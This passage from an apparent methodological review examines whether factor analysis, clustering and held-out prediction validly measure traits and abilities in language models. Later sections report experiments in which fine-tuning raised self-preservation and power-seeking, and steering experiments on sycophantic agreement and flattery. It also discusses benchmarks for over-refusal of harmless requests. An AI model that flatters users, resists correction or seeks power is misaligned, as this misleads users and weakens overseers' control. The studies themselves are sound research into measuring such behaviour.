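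Exploratory analysis of the HEXACO answers found factors in both models, but hardly any matched a human trait. The first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Researchers word some questionnaire items in the opposite direction and flip those scores before the analysis. If a model agrees with nearly every item in some sets of answers, those sets will score low on all the flipped items, which will then correlate regardless of topic.

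Average scores would have hidden the problem. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which Peereboom and colleagues note would have looked like a safety concern. GPT-4's honesty-humility scores correlated negatively with its dark trait scores, as they do in people, which could have seemed like evidence that the questionnaire worked.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't validly measure these traits in the models, and that the models may not have the traits at all. The first conclusion is better supported. In a human sample, each row of the score matrix is a different person, and the factors describe how people differ. Here the rows were replies from one model. They differed because the model chooses words partly at random and because the researchers varied its temperature, which sets how random those choices are. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of extraversion,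 all 401 replies would measure that same level, and there would be no differences in extraversion for a factor to describe.

They acknowledge that they treated each model as a population, and that the method fails if a model is more like one person. They argue that even then, the dark traits should correlate with honesty-humility in the usual direction. But random variation in one person's answers needn't follow the pattern of differences between people.

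For a claim about how AI models differ, the respondents are the models, and related models count for less than one each. Repeated runs make each model's average more precise but don't add respondents. This is especially clear in the data from Contreras, where each statement had its own conversation. A model's answers in "run 7" have only the run number in common, so within one model the answers to different statements should be uncorrelated. The study weighted each of the 375 rows (25 models with 15 runs each) by 1/15 to allow for the repetition, but equal weights don't change the correlations, and therefore don't change the loadings.

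Counting runs as respondents may also explain the 19 factors from parallel analysis, which Contreras attributes mainly to minor effects of the method. In random tables with 375 independent rows and 240 columns, the first eigenvalue is only about 3.2. If 25 models answered 240 unrelated statements with perfect consistency, they would produce 24 nonzero eigenvalues, ranging from about 4 to 17. Some randomness between runs would lower these, but many would still be large enough to count as factors.

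Researchers can also create variety by asking one model to play different people. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 either 150 short character sketches or the demographic details of 1,000 real survey respondents. GPT-4's answers came closest to human data when it played the sketched characters, though the Big Five traits correlated with one another much more strongly than in people. With the demographic details, many of the scales were unreliable, and the confirmatory analysis for GPT-4 failed.

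More recently, Zhang and Ma (2026) had more success in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They asked newer models to answer as particular people, in some cases supplying those people's earlier survey answers. They tested separately whether the items formed the same groups as in human data and whether the loadings were equal. In the first of two personality studies, the groups often returned at least in part, but the loadings never matched, and more than half of the items differed significantly.

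One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five expected groups even when the prompt contained only the task. It may be grouping items with similar meanings, or it may have learned the questionnaire's structure from its training data. Finding a human grouping in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has the corresponding traits.

### Clusters that return

Clusters have no loadings, so researchers compare which models are grouped together. The Rand index is the share of model pairs that two clusterings treat the same way, either by placing both models in one cluster or by separating them. Like φ, it can be high by chance. If an analyst twice divides 100 models at random into ten groups of ten, the two clusterings will agree on about 83% of pairs, because most pairs are in different groups both times.

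The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

adjusted index = (Rand index − chance value) / (1 − chance value)

The adjusted Rand index averages zero for unrelated clusterings and is 1 for identical ones. In the example, a Rand index of 0.90 becomes an adjusted index of 0.39. Zhang and Ma also corrected for chance when they studied groups of associated words, comparing the agreement between models and people with that of random groups of the same sizes. The agreement was better than chance but only partial.

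Masoero and colleagues compare two studies by first clustering each one separately. They then assign the second study's cases to the first study's clusters and measure how well this matches the second study's own clusters. They warn that clusters can be stable within each study and still differ between studies, because the studies may use different instruments or designs. Because one cluster may return while another doesn't, they also calculate agreement for individual clusters. In one simulation, two data sets shared two clusters but differed in a third, and the score for the cluster missing from the second data set was close to zero.

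*ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) checks whether the clusters in a single data set are stable by repeatedly clustering a large random part of the data and assigning the remaining cases to the resulting clusters. If the clusters are stable, each case will nearly always go to the same one. On three sets of breast-cancer data, some of the clusterings failed this check, contrary to earlier reports. The method samples without replacement because many statisticians consider bootstrapping unsuitable for clusters. A bootstrap sample of 25 models contains only about 16 different ones, and exact copies of a model always cluster together.

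Sorooshyari and colleagues describe replicability as necessary but not sufficient, and the earlier example of a single bell curve split in two shows why. If two studies each apply k-means to 100 models from that distribution, both will cut near the mean, and the two cuts will agree on more than 90% of models, for an adjusted Rand index of about 0.7. With 1,000 models in each study, the index rises to about 0.9, although there are no groups to find. Agreement between studies supports a claim about types of model only if it exceeds the agreement between pairs of samples simulated from a single continuous group.

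## Prediction of held-out tasks and outside measures

Researchers can test whether a grouping helps to predict unmeasured scores by hiding some known scores, predicting them from the rest and comparing the predictions with the real values. Chance groupings do badly on this test because the noise in the visible scores doesn't recur in the hidden ones. Artefacts and shared lineage can both produce good predictions, however, so what the test shows depends heavily on which scores the researchers hide.

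### Entries, models and tests

The easiest check is to hide single entries in the score table, such as one model's coding score, and predict each from the rest, including that model's other scores and every other model's coding score. A good prediction shows that the table contains overlapping information, but the overlap may be between models rather than between tests. For example, if the table includes a near-copy of the model, the analyst could predict the hidden score by copying the near-copy's coding score.

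Hiding whole models better matches the situation an evaluator faces when a new model comes out. The analyst finds the factors without the hidden models, then uses a few of each hidden model's scores to predict the others. Success shows that the relations between tests extend beyond the models used to find the factors. The evidence is stronger if the hidden models are newer than the rest, and stronger still if their developers have no other models in the table.

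Predicting scores on a held-out test shows whether the factors reflect more than quirks of the original tests. The prediction requires the held-out test's loadings on the factors, which the analyst must either estimate from some models' scores on that test or fix in advance. The result also depends on how much the held-out test differs from the original ones. If the same judge marks them all, the judge's preferences could account for all of the predictive success.

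### Filling in a missing score

Suppose two models take two tests, and one of the four scores is missing.

| | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | ? |

If a single factor determines every score, each score is the model's position on the factor multiplied by the test's loading, and the table of scores has rank one. Model A scores 60 on coding and 40 on maths, and model B scores 30 on coding. B's coding score is half of A's, so its maths score should also be half of A's, or 20. In a rank-two table, each score is the sum of two such products, one per factor. Two factors can fit any four scores perfectly, so they would fit this table whether B's maths score was 20 or 90, and they can't be used to predict it.

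Larger tables can support more factors, but each added factor increases the number of values to estimate. A table of *m* models and *b* tests with rank *r* has *r*(*m* + *b* − *r*) free values. For 84 models and 133 tests, that is 216 values with one factor, 430 with two and 2,070 with ten. If about 2,600 scores are known, ten factors leave only about 1.3 scores per value, and the estimates will mostly fit noise.

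Cross-validation can be used to choose the number of factors. The analyst divides the known scores into parts at random, hides one part at a time and predicts it from the rest with one factor, then two, and so on. The error usually falls while the added factors are real and well estimated, then rises as further factors fit noise in the visible scores. The analyst keeps the number of factors with the lowest error. This number is best for prediction with the available data, but it may be smaller than the number of real factors, because a weak but real factor can make predictions worse if there are too few scores to estimate its loadings.

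### Two numbers for each model

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied this method to published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells had a score. They kept one setting for each model and one version of each benchmark, because otherwise the method could predict one variant's score almost directly from another's. The error on hidden scores was lowest with two factors, whether they used raw scores or log-odds, and rose with more factors.

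They then made the test harder by removing a group of newer models and learning the factors from older ones. Two factors again predicted best on the log-odds scale. In a related test, they predicted the scores of 27 models from five of each model's own scores and tables that predated its release. The median error was 4.83 points, only slightly worse than the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random. Sampling noise couldn't have produced this accuracy. It is good for a typical prediction, since changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, although half of the errors were larger than 4.83 points.

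The evidence for the second factor is weaker than for the first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two components capture over 90% of the variance in every complete block of the table they examined, but the first alone captures between 78% and 90%, which leaves little for the second to add. Their final prediction method, BenchPress, starts from each model's average standardised score and then adds two factors. That average works like a general factor with equal loadings, so BenchPress in effect describes each model with three numbers.

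The first factor has positive loadings on all 133 benchmarks. The second has coding and long documents at one end and competition maths and web research at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude. This resembles Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component, although that component put agentic tasks and maths at opposite ends. Age may also be involved, since the five models at the coding end all date from 2025 or earlier, while the benchmarks at the other end include two maths competitions from 2026. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the loadings after filling the table's empty cells with rank-two predictions, so more than three-quarters of the table was estimated.

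An evaluator who wants to save money could run just five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Scores on these five predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure is probably optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table. The method was also tested only on published scores, and developers decide which results to publish. It may be less accurate for the scores they left out, and no reanalysis can remove this limit.

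### Guessing from a relative

A model's scores can be predicted even if the tests are unrelated to each other. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to forecast the performance of new ones. Their simplest method predicted a model's answer to a question by averaging the answers of its relatives, mainly the parent models that developers had fine-tuned or merged to make it. Across 200 test models, the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.52. The correlation was 0.26 for a neural network that used each model's size, architecture and type, along with other models' results, and 0.58 for a method that combined lineage with low-rank prediction.

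When analysts use held-out scores to test a factor, related models' scores leak information about the hidden ones. Averaging relatives' scores on the same test can predict a hidden score without using any factors or the model's results on other tests. For example, suppose 100 models belong to 20 families of five, and relatives' scores on each test correlate at 0.8, but scores on different tests are unrelated. If the analyst hides each score in turn and predicts it by averaging the four relatives' scores on that test, the predictions will correlate at about 0.87 with the hidden scores. Hiding all of a model's scores makes no difference, because its relatives are still in the table. The correlation falls to zero only if the analyst hides the whole family.

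A low-rank method can exploit the same leak less directly. If a model's visible scores reveal its family, extra factors that identify families will improve the predictions, so cross-validation will retain them.

The leak is larger on some tests than others. Among models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, averaging relatives' scores gave a correlation of 0.61 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but only 0.18 on IFEval. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how well a model follows instructions more than it changes knowledge or complex reasoning. A held-out check is therefore most at risk from the leak on tests where fine-tuning changes scores least.

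Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed duplicate settings, but this prevents only part of the leakage between related models. Four developers supplied 54 of the 84 models, and when a new model is hidden, its predecessors usually remain in the table. Hiding all of one developer's models at a time would show how much of the accuracy depends on seeing other models from the same developer.

### Putting size into the factor model

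Model size is another possible source of good predictions. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The structured capabilities model in that study combines factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from size:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loadings × capabilities + error

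Each model has several capabilities, and size can affect each one differently. The scores are on a log-odds scale that accounts for guessing, since even a poor model gets half the two-option questions right.

When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which reduced the first component's share of the variance from 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains some of what the tasks share, but a large first component remains. Parallel analysis suggested five factors for the original scores and six after the effect of size was removed.

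Kearns calls the dominant factor an illusory proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, which used log-odds and included size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a third version, with log-odds and no size variable, gave almost the same split of 41% and 37%. Switching to log-odds therefore broke up the dominant factor, and including size made very little difference.

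The fit statistics are also inconclusive. Adding size slightly worsened CFI and RMSEA but improved AIC and BIC, which reward higher likelihood and penalise extra parameters. That improvement shows that size carries information about the scores, which few people would dispute.

Kearns then hid each task in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He estimated the hidden task's loadings from the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This test is demanding because the predictions must generalise to both a new task and better models.

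| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about 18% of the time. One task, working out when someone was free, accounts for 70% of the gap between the two methods' average errors. Kearns reports that the difference isn't significant (p = 0.64). A more sensitive test, which compares the two methods' errors task by task, gives a p-value of about 0.18. The comparison left out the ordinary factor model, so it can't show whether including size improves prediction.

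The gap between either method and size alone is much clearer, with both methods doing better than size on all 19 tasks. If size were all that the tasks had in common, scores on the other 18 could hardly have improved the predictions so much. But those scores may have helped because they reflect which models are related, since many entries on this leaderboard are built from the same few base models. All 19 tasks also come from one benchmark and use multiple choice, so even a fully hidden task is fairly similar to the others.

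### Convergent and discriminant validity

The held-out test can also come from a different benchmark meant to measure the same thing. Psychologists check such comparisons for convergent validity, which means that different measures of one trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits agree less. A battery can easily pass the first check and fail the second, because a general factor or a shared judge will make all the measures agree.

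Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod table in 1959, which separates these influences by measuring every trait with every method. Here is a fictitious example with two traits and two methods.

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, judge | Honesty, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | 1 | | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.60 | 1 | | |
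| Refusal, judge | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 | |
| Honesty, judge | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |

Scores that share neither a trait nor a method correlate at 0.125 on average. Sharing a trait raises that to 0.325, and sharing a method raises it to 0.625. An analyst who had only the two judge-scored tests would see a correlation of 0.65 and might report a factor of good conduct, but the full table shows that most of that correlation comes from the shared method.

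Benchmark developers rarely make comparisons like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Just over half gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities or behaviours.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores were too sensitive to answer format, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

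Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability agreed with each other, but most didn't distinguish one ability from another. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves, and only summarisation stood apart. Many safety benchmarks didn't agree even with others meant to measure the same thing. Correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several different behaviours. Either way, a good result on one bias benchmark gives an evaluator little assurance about the result on another.

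Desai and colleagues also tested whether one trait or two better predicted held-out answers to individual questions. Two traits helped most for refusal paired with over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. But models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as they would if a single trait, caution, affected both in opposite directions. In the one-trait version, more of the trait must raise both scores, so it can't describe that pattern. The researchers avoided this problem when comparing privacy and unsafe behaviour with capability by reversing the scores for those two, but they don't describe doing the same for over-refusal, so the result is poor evidence for two traits.

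The scoring method strongly influenced how benchmarks correlated. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, judge-scored and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.53 and the concept coefficient fell slightly below zero. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the judge-scored refusal tests.

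Part of this may be a real difference in behaviour. Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can recognise the safe answer, while free-response tests measure what it does when someone asks for help with a crime. The benchmarks also weren't designed as a full multitrait-multimethod table, so format and content partly overlap. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about any factor whose tests all use a judge.

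Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues had reason to expect this because BBQ had loaded on the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' data, so the finding is a successful prediction with mostly different models.

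Their second example, DecodingTrust-Fair, is less convincing. They noticed its strong correlations with knowledge benchmarks in the full table and then tested for them in the same table, so the test is not independent evidence. Neither analysis controlled for general ability, so BBQ may correlate with reasoning benchmarks because it depends on general ability rather than on reasoning in particular.

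### Nomological networks

Researchers need a theory to decide which benchmarks should agree. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that psychologists define a trait by its place in a nomological network, a set of expected relations among traits and test scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that AI researchers should write down such a network before building a benchmark. A network for reasoning might include a positive relation with working memory and no relation with emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, combine them into a reasoning score and check whether the expected relations appear.

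Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Denny Borsboom argues, in his causal account, that a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. That is hard to show for a language model, because researchers have traced mostly narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside models. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score. Freiesleben thinks this helps too little in deciding what "reasoning" means.

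A network is useful for judging factors because it commits researchers to predictions that can fail. Almost any two capability tests correlate positively across a wide range of models, so a positive correlation between reasoning and memory only weakly supports the network. It is a better test to predict that two measures will not correlate, or to predict an outside measure, such as a model's errors on real tax returns if someone plans to use it for tax work. Contreras's questionnaire failed a check against an outside measure, since models' descriptions of themselves hardly predicted how people rated their behaviour.

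Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities, as a first network. This keeps the meaning of "reasoning" close to ordinary use, but the theory may not suit language models. Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit it to a battery of AI tests. Such a failure could mean the theory is wrong for AI models or the benchmarks are bad measures, and the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmark design is so immature, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks would never find out if the theory was wrong.

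### Equal predictions from different factors

Even if a network passes every check and the factors predict hidden scores well, the names of the factors are still partly a matter of choice, because the factors can be rotated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their two factors general capability and a leaning towards certain domains, but a rotated pair, with one factor mainly for coding and the other mainly for maths, could predict exactly the same scores.

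Accurate predictions don't identify a cause either. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and replies that a real cause should at least produce correlations. But different causes can produce the same correlations, and therefore the same forecasts. For example, one general ability might affect two tests or, as in Thomson's theory, the tests might draw on overlapping sets of small skills. The two explanations imply different results when a developer improves one of those small skills. If the skills are separate, only the tests that use it should improve.

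## Experiments that change one behaviour and measure the rest

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the columns of a correlation matrix can be proportional without a general factor. Spearman had taken proportional columns as proof of a general factor because he thought nothing else could produce them. A single factor does produce them, since each correlation is then the product of two loadings.

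Each of Thomson's ten "tests" was the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards two to five. Tests correlated because they shared dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, as if testing 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, under which the columns of the correlation table should correlate at 1 after a correction for sampling error. The four pairs of columns that qualified averaged 1.04. Anyone who didn't know about the dice would have reported a general factor. Thomson calculated that even 1,000 boys would not be enough to distinguish his correlations from those produced by a real general factor.

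Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson replied that the criterion would still wrongly accept his arrangement and many others. *A gaggle of g's* recounts how his theory later developed into one of "sampled bonds", like the earlier example of overlapping small skills. Thomson claimed to have shown that the correlations left open whether general ability exists, but he never claimed to have disproved it.

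### Abilities that help one another

A general factor can also appear if abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. This is the mutualism model, which van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, borrow from the study of ecosystems. A child with a large vocabulary may learn to reason faster, for instance, and better reasoning may help the child to learn words. The growth of ability *i* is

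d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the ability's level, *aᵢ* its growth rate, *Kᵢ* the limit it would reach alone and *Mᵢⱼ* the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others.

Weak links between abilities can be enough to produce the correlations expected from a single common factor. Suppose ten abilities have uncorrelated limits with equal variance, and each point of one ability adds 0.08 points to each of the others. Every pair will then correlate at 0.58, and the first component will capture 62% of the variance. A single factor on which all ten abilities load at 0.76 would give the same correlations. Something similar could happen while a language model trains, if learning to program makes maths easier to learn.

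Studies that follow people over time offer some support. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, which covered 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. But both studies were observational, so other differences between the participants might explain the gains.

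### The case for a common cause

Most psychologists who use *g* still treat it as a real attribute that causes performance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Van der Maas and colleagues compare such a cause to the temperature that produces the readings on several poor thermometers. A factor could instead be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without affecting them.

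Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against Thomson that some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. They also pointed out that seemingly unrelated tasks, such as visual and memory scanning, can correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Gignac argued against mutualism that *g* is already stable from the age of three, when abilities have had little time to reinforce each other. He also argued that a web of influences would be unlikely to produce a pattern that one factor fits. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his premise. The ten equal links above do produce such a pattern, though real links are unlikely to be so regular.

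Both sides could be partly right. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* suggests that *g* might summarise many separate processes in the brain and still act as a single cause at the psychological level.

### What changing one behaviour can show

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, derive a rule for the strict version of a common cause, in which nothing affects the tests except through the factor. If a treatment changes the scores on two tests, measured in standard deviations, then

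change in test 1 / loading of test 1 = change in test 2 / loading of test 2

In the fictitious battery, honesty loaded at 0.97 and privacy at 0.91. If the strict claim is true, training that raises honesty by 0.97 standard deviations must also raise privacy by 0.91. If honesty rises and privacy doesn't, the claim is false, however well one factor fits the correlations. The rule also applies to differences not produced by experiment, such as those between two developers' models. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single cause behind the answers.

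However, training can break the rule for an uninteresting reason. Drilling pupils on word lists raises only their vocabulary scores, whether or not general ability exists. The untargeted behaviours are more informative, because there is no direct reason to expect the training to move one of them more than another.

| Source of the grouping | Effect of training one behaviour on the others |
|---|---|
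| One common cause | All shift in proportion to their loadings, whichever behaviour is the target, or none shifts |
| Overlapping elements | Only those that use the changed elements shift, so the pattern depends on the target |
| Mutual reinforcement | Those linked to the target shift, and the shift grows as training continues |
| Separate causes that coincide | None shifts |

The evidence would support a common cause if the untargeted behaviours changed in the same proportions whichever behaviour was targeted and whichever method was used. It would count against one if those proportions varied with the target, or if two untargeted behaviours with similar loadings responded very differently. Mutual reinforcement could also produce the proportions that a common cause predicts. In the ten-ability example, raising one ability raises each of the other nine by about 22% as much. But reinforcement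 during training can't explain effects that appear as soon as someone changes a finished model's instructions.

### Twenty-four traits, induced in four ways

Hunter and colleagues induced traits by giving a model an instruction, showing it eight example answers, fine-tuning it on 50 example answers, or rewarding it through reinforcement learning for answers that showed the trait. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (from before its training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method was possible on every model. One judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored all the answers. The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because they barely moved it. They also included 21 runs that lowered a trait.

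Each altered model was a row in a score matrix, with 73 to 89 rows per starting model. The factor analysis of the 19 traits closest to human personality gave three factors, which accounted for about half of the variance.

| Factor | Strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
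| 3 | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Each model's factors matched the consensus of the other two with a φ of at least 0.92. With shuffled data, φ exceeded 0.58 only 5% of the time, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

The number of factors is less certain. Parallel analysis supported three for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when Hunter and colleagues used just the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait. That left 14 to 18 rows per model. With so few rows and 19 traits, noise alone gives a first eigenvalue above 4, compared with about 2.2 for the full sets, so the smaller analysis could easily have missed real factors. The full analysis may overcount them, because up to four of its rows come from attempts to induce the same trait. Those rows aren't independent, which makes the thresholds too low.

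### Controls for the effects of training itself

Fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour whatever the examples are about. To measure this, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on examples designed to elicit "nothing in particular". This training moved Qwen3.5-9B's traits about half as far as typical spillover (the change in traits that a run didn't target).

They also calculated drift, the average change in a trait across all the fine-tuning runs aimed at other traits. Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards claiming sentience (+0.72 on the study's standardised scale) and away from caring about the user (−0.99). The neutral examples moved these traits in the same directions, by +0.15 and −0.34. Drift alone had a 0.58 correlation with the spillover from individual fine-tuning runs, so much of the spillover had little to do with the trait being trained. Qwen's drift also closely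 matched the difference between the model and its base version (a correlation of 0.88), as if fine-tuning partly undid its training as an assistant.

Before the factor analysis, the researchers subtracted each method's average spillover. This removes drift that is the same in every run, but not differences in how far the runs drifted. If some runs moved a model twice as far as others in the same direction, the traits would still rise and fall together, and the analysis would produce a factor that measured little more than the strength of the training. Runs that moved the trait they targeted further did move the other traits further (a correlation of 0.45). Comparing each trait's drift with its factor loadings would show whether any of the three factors is mostly drift.

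As a check on the judge, Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored 1,200 answers. Its scores correlated with the original ones at 0.92 across all traits, but this partly reflects agreement that some traits are rarer than others. Within single traits, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. Both judges used the same prompts, so they could share a bias, and people made only spot checks. Hunter and colleagues guarded against overlapping tests by scoring every reference answer for all the traits and replacing questions that also elicited unintended traits.

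### What the three models still had in common

The match between models is weaker evidence than a φ of 0.92 suggests, because all three models had the same training examples, test questions and judge. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each and raised punitiveness by 0.62. A fall in the second factor would change all three scores in these directions, and the changes are roughly in proportion to the loadings, as a common cause requires. But the same pattern would appear if the 50 cooperation examples happened to be curt, because every model trained on them would become less warm.

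Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never show one trait alone, and a side experiment suggests that a model can pick up the other traits too. They fine-tuned an older Llama model on answers by three other models, without asking for any trait. The Llama model's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers in two cases, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but the third correlation (0.38) was no better than chance.

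Shared examples can't be the whole explanation, though. Reinforcement learning used no example answers, but its spillover still correlated at 0.63 between models, compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning runs did share their questions and a judge, whose scores were also the reward. Spillover from the two methods correlated at only 0.42, so the effects of inducing a trait depend a good deal on the training method.

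Some large effects also fall outside the factors. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of any benign trait on a worrying one. Self-preservation loads on none of the three factors (its strongest loading is −0.07), and it was also the exception in Petrova and Burden's survey. An evaluator could not have predicted this effect from the factors.

The effects were not consistently mutual either. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Across all pairs of traits, the effect of training A on B correlated only weakly with the effect of training B on A under fine-tuning (0.18), and more strongly under reinforcement learning (0.56). Two traits can still share a cause despite some asymmetry, because training one may act on the cause while training the other changes only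 that trait. But a researcher can't find out which benign traits increase power-seeking just by training for power-seeking and measuring what else changes.

Each run used a single random seed, so individual figures may be unreliable. Seed noise would differ between models, so it is unlikely to have produced the overall pattern. A more serious limit is that the rows are versions of one model, altered in ways the researchers chose. Adding ten more ways to make the model boastful would strengthen the first factor without any change in how models work. The factors describe how this model responds to these interventions, not how independently developed models differ.

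Behavioural factors need not correspond to anything simple inside the model either. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits changed a Qwen model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Only one of the six behavioural factors in that version appeared in these changes more clearly than expected by chance. Traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in their activation changes than random pairs of traits.

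A stronger replication would give each model examples by a different writer, use different judges and run several seeds. It could then fix the loadings using half of the target traits and use them to predict the proportions of the spillover from the other half.

### Separating kinds of sycophancy

Researchers can also intervene on activations directly. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. They used simple sums and facts that the model had been shown to get right. For each behaviour, they took the model's average activations when the behaviour was present and subtracted the average when it was absent. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answers, which is called steering, makes the behaviour more or less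 common.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the model layers where the researchers intervened. They are good evidence that praise and agreement are separable, because steering one could have raised the other but mostly didn't.

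The steering results are much weaker evidence for separating agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. Without steering, the models agreed with practically every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered false agreement upwards and true agreement downwards. A single tendency to agree with the user would have given the same results, because strengthening it could only add false agreement and weakening it could only remove true agreement.

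A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, avoids part of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers. Steering had 4.5 times as much effect on its target as on the other behaviour when the target was false agreement, and 2.9 times as much when it was true agreement. The activations also support treating the two kinds of agreement as distinct, because their directions were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07).

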